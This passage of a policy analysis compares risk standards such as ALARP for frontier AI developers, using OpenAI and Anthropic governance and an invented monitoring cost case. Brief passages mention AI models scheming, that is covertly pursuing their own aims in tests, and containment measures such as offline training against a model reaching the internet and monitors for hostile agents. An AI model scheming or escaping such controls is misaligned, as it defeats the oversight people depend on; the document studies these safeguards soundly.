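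This is the clearest case of a developer giving up a release because of the risk that remained. Nobody could have predicted the decision from the words "sufficiently minimized", which would also have allowed a more lenient one. A regulator enforcing ALARP would ask, about both the withheld model and the one OpenAI released, what further training would have cost and how much it would have reduced the deception.

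### Safety cases for training

On the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run before it continues. The documents cover the training, the containment of the model and the monitoring of its behaviour. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Documenting safety during training partly answers Feakins and colleagues, who objected that AI developers begin to argue for safety only when a model is finished.

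卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains how the review works:

1. The training team writes its argument that the run is safe.
2. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and assesses the risk independently, and the team must respond to it.
3. Senior leaders responsible for research and safety, including the chief scientist, review the argument. Any one of them can veto the run.
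4. If staff do not respond to a high-priority safety alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

The dissenting report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2024, except that an employee writes it instead of an independent expert. The veto also shifts the burden of proof to the team, which must convince every reviewer. But the procedure does not specify how much risk is too much, so two reviewers could accept the same facts and disagree about whether to use the veto. It also does not require the team to list the safeguards it rejected and their costs.

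OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, extended the company's controls to the whole life of a model. It divides that life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains frontier models without an internet connection. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

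Such measures could become the recognised good practice that frontier AI lacks. If a regulator endorsed offline training, for example, an inspector could require every developer to use it without calculating the probability of an escape. At present, OpenAI can withdraw the measure when it chooses, and its competitors need not adopt it.

Developers also keep the documents they write to comply with the law separate from their voluntary ones. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has had a separate compliance framework since December 2025. If the most ambitious promises appear only in the voluntary documents, this separation may limit the effect of a law such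 as SB 53, which penalises companies for breaking their frameworks.

### Who makes the decision

In all six companies, people inside the company decide whether the risk is acceptable.

| Company | Who decides | Who can check or overrule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust must approve if comparison with rivals plays a major role |
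| OpenAI | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | A board committee can reverse the decision |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | Not specified; version 2.0 had named three internal councils |
| Meta | A leadership team | No board risk committee described |
| Microsoft | Senior executives with delegated authority | Internal auditors, though perhaps only on procedure |
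| xAI | Not clearly specified | Outside reviewers, if xAI chooses to involve them |

OpenAI's leaders can reject the advisory group's recommendations or decide without consulting it. The board committee has more power than the group because it can order a different course of action. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve decisions about developing and deploying models and also oversees the policy that governs those decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer's role is to make decisions or to challenge them. Companies in banking and aviation usually separate these roles so that commercial pressure on one person does not weaken both.

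Anthropic gives outsiders a larger formal role than the other developers do, but the role is narrow. The company must obtain an external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time and must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release. A separate yearly review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures but does not assess whether the results were safe.

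Anthropic has also changed the threshold for automated AI research that triggers the external review, clarifying it in April 2026 after readers found it ambiguous and revising it again in July. Part of the test is now whether the overall rate of AI progress doubles, so that two years' progress happens in one. If a normal year's progress equals the gain from a ninefold increase in computing power, the threshold is a year's progress equal to the gain from roughly an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic does not count this part of the test as met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by the same amount.

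### The exchange over shared capability limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Such an agreement could remove the excuse that a company that takes care will only be overtaken by a careless one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, notes that OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a company must do to pass the check.

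OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and a better model that gives it 1 in 5 has a perplexity of 5. Developers can calculate perplexity easily, but it is an even less direct measure of harm than a test of hacking or biology, since a model that predicts text well may be safe or dangerous depending on its training and safeguards.

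Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

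The companies agree that they need a common standard but disagree about how to measure it. If they settled on one that required strong safety arguments from everyone, Anthropic's conditional promise would require it to match or exceed its competitors' safety for its most capable models, and to delay those models until it did. A single developer that stayed outside the agreement and reached the same capability could release Anthropic from that promise.

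## One safeguard decision judged under each standard

The same safeguard can be required under one proposal and optional under another. The table compares the main proposals and laws and shows whether each adopts ALARP, only describes it or replaces it with another test.

| Proposal | Operative words | ALARP | Who judges | Who must prove what | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government guidance, 2023 | Developers may accept a risk once it is "as low as reasonably practicable" | Described | The developer | Not specified | No |
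| Fraser and Bello y Villarino | Reasonableness, with ALARP as a possible "third way" | Suggested as a fallback | The provider, with regulators and affected people | Not specified | No |
| Koessler and colleagues | Set a limit on risk and use it to choose capability thresholds | Described | The company for now, regulators later | The company justifies its thresholds | No |
| Seoul commitments | Stay below a risk "deemed intolerable" | Replaced | The company | The company assesses that residual risk is below its threshold | No |
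| Clymer and colleagues; Wasil and colleagues | Keep the chance of catastrophe below a limit | Replaced | A regulator, or an industry committee | The developer shows that risk is below the limit | No |
| Buhl and colleagues | Meet a stated safety objective | Described | An internal team, auditor or regulator | The developer shows that the system meets the objective | No |
| Campos and colleagues | Keep risk within a stated tolerance | Replaced | The company, its auditors and third parties | The developer shows that its safeguards are sufficient | No |
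| Feakins and colleagues | May deploy once more reduction is "grossly disproportionate" | Partly adopted | The risk owner | The risk owner documents its actions | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Residual risk "judged to be acceptable"; reduction "in as far as technically feasible" | Replaced | The provider, then regulators | The provider shows compliance if a regulator asks | From December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | Acceptable risk under the provider's own criteria | Replaced | The provider, then the AI Office | The provider justifies its criteria | Article 55 is; the Code is voluntary |
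| California's SB 1047 | "Reasonable care"; no "unreasonable risk" | Replaced | Courts | The state shows that the developer fell short | Vetoed |
| California's SB 53 | Follow the company's own framework | Replaced | Courts | The state shows that the company broke it | Yes |
| Commons committee, 2026 | "Prevent harm" | Replaced | Not specified | Not specified | No |
| Australia's six duties | Assess risks, allow evaluation, report incidents | Replaced | A new regulator | Not specified | Not yet |
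| OpenAI's framework | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Replaced | Company leaders | Staff persuade the leaders | No |
| Anthropic's policy | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | Replaced | Company leaders | The company explains its reasoning in a risk report | No |

### An invented case

Suppose a developer could monitor its users more closely for $50 million a year. Without the extra monitoring, there is a 0.02% chance each year that someone will use its model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The extra monitoring would cut that chance to 0.01%. These figures are invented.

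The expected saving is 0.01% of 10,000, or one life a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the monitoring costs five times its benefit. Under a test that weighs cost and benefit evenly, such as the Hand formula, the developer could refuse the monitoring.

Under ALARP, whether the developer must pay for the monitoring depends on the disproportion factor. A factor of 3 puts the ceiling at $30 million, so the developer can refuse, while a factor of 10 raises it to $100 million, so the developer must pay.

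*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for inspectors of major hazards, helps to choose between the two. The factor is at least 1 and possibly 2 near the broadly acceptable band, and at least 10 at the boundary with intolerable risk. Inspectors use their judgement between those points.

The invented attack is hard to place on this scale. Without monitoring, the expected toll is two deaths a year, which is a risk of about 1 in 4 billion for each person in the world. That is far below HSE's broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. But HSE also proposed to treat an accident killing 50 people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The attack has that same chance, 0.02%, and would kill 10,000 people.

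HSE tells inspectors to consider both kinds of risk and to require a measure if it is reasonably practicable on either basis. That favours a factor of 10. But the argument depends on the 1-in-5,000 figure, which HSE warned against applying to very different hazards.

A fixed limit of 0.05% a year would not require the monitoring, because the developer is already below it. The Dutch rule for accidents with many deaths would allow an event of this size only once in 100 billion years, so the model would fail that limit with or without monitoring.

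Under a state-of-the-art test, the developer must look at what its leading competitors do. If most of them monitor users this closely, it probably has to do the same. If only one does, the answer depends on how "state of the art" is defined. HSE would not expect such monitoring until it had recognised the practice, while the EU Code's definition goes beyond what the industry already accepts as best practice.

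A rule requiring every technically feasible reduction in risk, like the one in Article 9, would make the monitoring compulsory whatever it cost. A test of whether the model's benefits exceed its risks would not require it, because the expected harm without monitoring is $20 million a year and a model with $1 billion of benefits would pass easily. Under SB 53, the developer would need the monitoring only if it had promised monitoring in its own framework.

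### A tenfold error in either direction

Suppose the developer has misjudged the chance of an attack by a factor of ten. Monitoring still halves the chance, so the absolute reduction is ten times smaller or larger than the developer estimated.

| | Ten times smaller | Original estimate | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an attack, before and after | 0.002% to 0.001% | 0.02% to 0.01% | 0.2% to 0.1% |
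| Expected lives saved a year | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Value of the benefit | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million |
| Even weighing | Not required | Not required | Required |
| ALARP, factor of 3 | Not required | Not required | Required |
| ALARP, factor of 10 | Not required | Required | Required |
| Limit of 0.05% | Not required | Not required | Required, but not enough |
| State of the art | Depends on leading developers | Depends on leading developers | Depends on leading developers |
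| Every feasible reduction | Required | Required | Required |
| Benefits of $1 billion against risks | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The result changes most under the fixed limit. At the original estimate, the developer does not need the monitoring. If the risk is ten times larger, even the monitored model is at twice the limit, and the developer cannot release it without further safeguards.

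Much smaller errors would also change some of these results. With a factor of 10, ALARP stops requiring the monitoring if its true effect is less than half the estimate. With a factor of 3, ALARP starts to require it once the effect is about 1.7 times the estimate. The developer exceeds the fixed limit if the true risk is more than 2.5 times the estimate. The result under even weighing is the least sensitive to error, because the benefit would have to be five times larger to justify the cost.

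### Whether ALARP needs reliable estimates

A common objection to ALARP for frontier AI is that the developer must weigh a known cost against a benefit nobody can measure. Koessler and colleagues point out that the relevant information is also divided, since companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences.

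The table supports part of this objection, since a tenfold error can reverse an ALARP decision. But the same error can also reverse a decision under a fixed limit or ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Three tests give the same answer in every column. One of them compares the model's total benefits with its total risks, and it never requires the monitoring because the benefits of $1 billion exceed even the largest expected harm, $200 million a year. The other two ignore the size of the risk, which creates other problems. A feasibility rule would require $50 million of monitoring even to save a tenth of a life a year, and a state-of-the-art rule would let developers omit the monitoring if they all did so.

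ALARP has also worked with poor estimates before. HSE accepts that estimates of how often an industrial accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, the same error as in the table. Its inspectors can still reach a decision because the dutyholder has to show that a measure's cost is grossly disproportionate. They take a precautionary approach if there is good reason to believe that serious harm could occur and the evidence is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out the measure confidently.

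In the invented case, the benefit could be from $1 million to $100 million. With a factor of 10, the ceiling on spending ranges from $10 million to $1 billion, and the developer must pay for the monitoring unless it can show that the lowest estimate is right. In an American negligence case, the same uncertainty would help the developer, because the injured person has to prove that the developer was careless.

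Using only the middle estimate can also mislead a developer. If all three estimates are equally likely, the average saving is 3.7 lives a year, worth $37 million, and the middle estimate understates this benefit by almost three-quarters. The average saving would justify the monitoring even with a factor of 3.

Precaution needs a limit, or a developer would have to pay for protection against anything people could imagine. HSE wants there to be evidence or a plausible account of how serious harm could come about, and it wants the measure to look reasonable at first sight. These conditions would exclude some far-fetched fears but few of the dangers that frontier developers already test for, because a plausible account exists for most of them.

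Decisions under ALARP are clearer for cheap safeguards. Suppose a simpler filter costs $2 million a year and is half as effective as the monitoring. Its benefit would be $500,000, $5 million or $50 million under the three estimates. With a factor of 10, the developer would have to install it in every case, so the decision does not depend on an accurate estimate.

Developers can sometimes measure a safeguard's relative effect on a risk more accurately than the risk itself. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming, where a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1% in tests. That reduction is useful evidence, but an ALARP calculation also requires an estimate of how likely scheming is to lead to a disaster outside the tests.

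### Collman, Rogero and Brewer on unreasonable confidence

Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer wrote the MIRI critique of safety frameworks in 2025, speaking for themselves rather than the institute. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as of early that year. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for estimating the probability of harm.

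They argue that the frameworks treat any danger missing from a company's list as small enough to ignore. Meta, for instance, would consider a catastrophe only if the company could identify the causal pathway to it. Google DeepMind described safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, but it could apply them only to models it had assessed as posing such risks. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails the test may still have it.

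This matters for the invented case because the developer's 0.02% assumes that its tests worked. Suppose there is a 5% chance that they missed a dangerous ability, and that the yearly chance of an attack would then be 1%. The total is

95% × 0.02% + 5% × 1% = 0.069%.

That is more than three times the developer's figure and above the 0.05% limit. If monitoring halves the risk in both situations, it saves about 3.5 lives a year, so ALARP requires it even with a factor of 3. If the developer turns on monitoring only when a test detects the ability, there is no protection in the situation that accounts for most of the risk.

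Collman, Rogero and Brewer therefore want companies to estimate the chance of disaster in ways they have not anticipated, even if the number is a guess. They say guesses of 20%, 2% and 0.2% have very different practical implications. But a rough guess can be enough when the decision isn't close. The $50 million of monitoring, which halves the risk of the invented attack, would pass even a plain cost-benefit test at all three levels.

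Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. A company that guessed 0.002% could use that number to justify refusing the monitoring. The guess helps only if the company has to defend it to someone who can reject it, so the burden of proof matters more than having a number.

The three writers do not propose ALARP, and their argument also exposes a weakness in it. They would halt any approach whose total risk exceeds its expected benefits. An ALARP duty without an upper limit would not require this, because it applies to one safeguard at a time. They believe the worst case is human extinction, and the ALARP calculation works for that case only if a regulator decides how large a harm to assume.

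Companies have since replaced most of the frameworks examined, but the criticism still applies to any ALARP calculation that covers only the dangers a developer has found. This is a strong reason for the calculation to include dangers that tests might have missed. The case for rejecting ALARP is weaker, because every other standard that uses an estimate has the same problem.

### Good practice in place of calculation

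British inspectors usually avoid these calculations by relying on good practice. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists the sources of good practice: official codes and guidance, technical standards, guidance agreed by a trade body, and unwritten practices that are well defined and established in an industry. HSE may accept that following relevant good practice settles all or part of the comparison between risk and cost.

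Some of these sources have legal force. If a prosecuted company has ignored the relevant part of an Approved Code of Practice, a court will find it at fault unless the company shows that it complied with the law in another way.

Good practice might not be enough where one event could harm many people and existing guidance does not fully cover the situation. The dutyholder must then consider further measures. In such cases, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operation than to arguments about the probability of failure, which is hardest to estimate here.

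If a regulator recognised the $50 million monitoring as good practice, the developer would need either the monitoring or an alternative at least as safe in all three versions of the case. The size of the risk would matter when the regulator decided whether to recognise the practice, but much less each time a company had to apply it.

Some frontier AI practices are candidates for recognition. Companies widely accept that they should test models for dangerous abilities and protect them against theft, and OpenAI's offline training is another possibility. HSE looks for practices that can be specified clearly, remove a hazard or control it at source, and depend as little as possible on people following procedures. Offline training fits this description well, and better than monitoring that depends on staff reading alerts and reacting in time.

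There is much less agreement about how good a safeguard against misuse or deception has to be. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework gives only "possible examples" of safeguards and of tests for them, and none for models at the Critical level. One example is monitors that detect a hostile AI agent's harmful behaviour "with a high recall rate", meaning they should catch most of it. An inspector could not enforce this requirement without knowing whether catching 80% was enough or 99.9% was needed.

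Feakins and colleagues suggest that the frontier AI industry could develop standards for the separate hazards behind companies' safety levels. They point to carmakers, which can follow an international standard with defined levels of safety integrity. Such standards would fill part of the gap, but a public body would also have to decide which of them satisfied the law.

An ALARP duty can apply even where good practice is scarce. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* explains that its ALARP guidance is for unusual work without established good practice, and for work that could cause a disaster. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. The UK government's *Principles and guidelines for the spaceflight regulator* already applies ALARP to a young industry, and borrows heavily from HSE's guidance.

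The comparison with spaceflight is encouraging but limited, because engineers can calculate where a failed rocket might fall. Frontier AI has enough settled practice for a regulator to enforce a basic level of security, containment and testing, but the regulator would still need some estimate of the danger to decide whether a developer that meets that level has done enough.

Any practice a regulator recognised would also need frequent revision. HSE expects new plants to meet current good practice but accepts that it may not be reasonably practicable to bring an old plant fully up to date. Developers replace models much faster than chemical companies replace plants, so a new practice would reach most of the models in use fairly quickly. It would not reach copies that people have already downloaded, because the developer cannot alter them.

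### A rich developer's ability to pay

Some frontier developers could easily afford $50 million, while for a new company it might be a year's income. Under ALARP, both have the same duty if their models pose the same risk. Safe Work Australia's *The meaning of 'reasonably practicable'*, guidance on the equivalent Australian duty, states that a business that cannot afford a control should give up the activity, unless the control's cost is clearly unreasonable given the risk.

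The same principle protects rich companies. If the monitoring cost $600 million a year and saved one life, a developer worth $1 trillion could refuse to do it, because the cost would be 60 times the benefit. The developer's wealth does not make the safeguard more effective, though people may feel that such a company should do more. A legislator who wanted to use that wealth for safety could tax the company and spend the money where it would save more lives.

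This could keep small companies out of frontier AI, though less often than it seems. A model with few users may give fewer attackers an opportunity, in which case monitoring would have less benefit and the duty could require less. This doesn't apply if a single user, or one thief who copies the model, could cause the whole disaster.

### When the main cost is delay

Some safeguards cost little to build but postpone a release. Suppose the developer could halve the risk by delaying its model three months for further safety training, and the model would then be in use for a year. The benefit is still $10 million, so a factor of 10 gives a ceiling of $100 million. The model would have earned $400 million in those three months.

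Whether the developer has to wait depends on whether that income would be lost or only delayed. UKOPA's draft of HSE's checklist distinguishes lost production from deferred production. Oil that stays in the ground while engineers repair a platform can still be sold later, so the operator can count little more than interest on the delayed income and some extra running costs as the cost of the delay.

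| What happens to the $400 million | Cost of the delay | ALARP with a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer earns it three months later, with interest at 4% a year | $4 million | Delay required |
| Customers keep using the old model, which earns $320 million | $80 million | Delay required |
| Customers leave and the developer earns nothing | $400 million | Delay not required |

Delaying an AI model may lose income that delaying oil production would only postpone, because a rival may overtake the model in the meantime. But the whole $400 million is rarely at stake, since most developers already have a model on sale. An inspector would need to consider both what the new model would have earned and what the company would still earn during the delay.

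The checklist also covers delays that better planning could avoid. If lost production is a major reason for refusing a measure, the dutyholder should show that doing the work during planned downtime would not change the result. A developer might likewise have to show that it could not have done the safety training while it prepared the product for release. That requirement would give it a reason to start the training early.

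### Lost benefits to users

A safeguard can also make a model less useful. Suppose a filter against biological weapons halves the same risk but blocks some legitimate research. The developer loses $5 million a year in subscriptions, and the researchers lose work worth $200 million.

UKOPA's checklist counts only costs to the dutyholder, not costs to others such as members of the public. The filter therefore costs $5 million against a benefit of $10 million, so the developer must install it. If the researchers' losses counted too, the cost would be $205 million, and the developer could refuse the filter even with a factor of 10.

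The exclusion makes sense for a factory, where a safety measure rarely leaves outsiders much worse off. It is harder to defend for a general-purpose model, where most of the benefit may go to users. Koessler and colleagues report that critics elsewhere have said ALARP causes harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation, and that criticism would have some merit here.

If a measure moves risk from one group to another, HSE subtracts the added risk from the measure's benefit, to the extent that the dutyholder controls that risk. If the filter also blocked urgent medical questions and caused one expected death a year, it would have no net benefit, so the developer would not have to use it.

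It is less clear whether a delayed medical discovery should count in the same way. A company might claim that its model will speed up research and save thousands of lives, so every month of delay will cause deaths. Koessler and colleagues observe that revenue may not reflect the value of scientific advances, so it would not settle how much weight to give these benefits. An AI law that excluded them could require safeguards that cause more deaths than they prevent. But if the law counted them in full, a developer could oppose any safeguard that delayed its model by citing a very large estimate that would be almost impossible to check.
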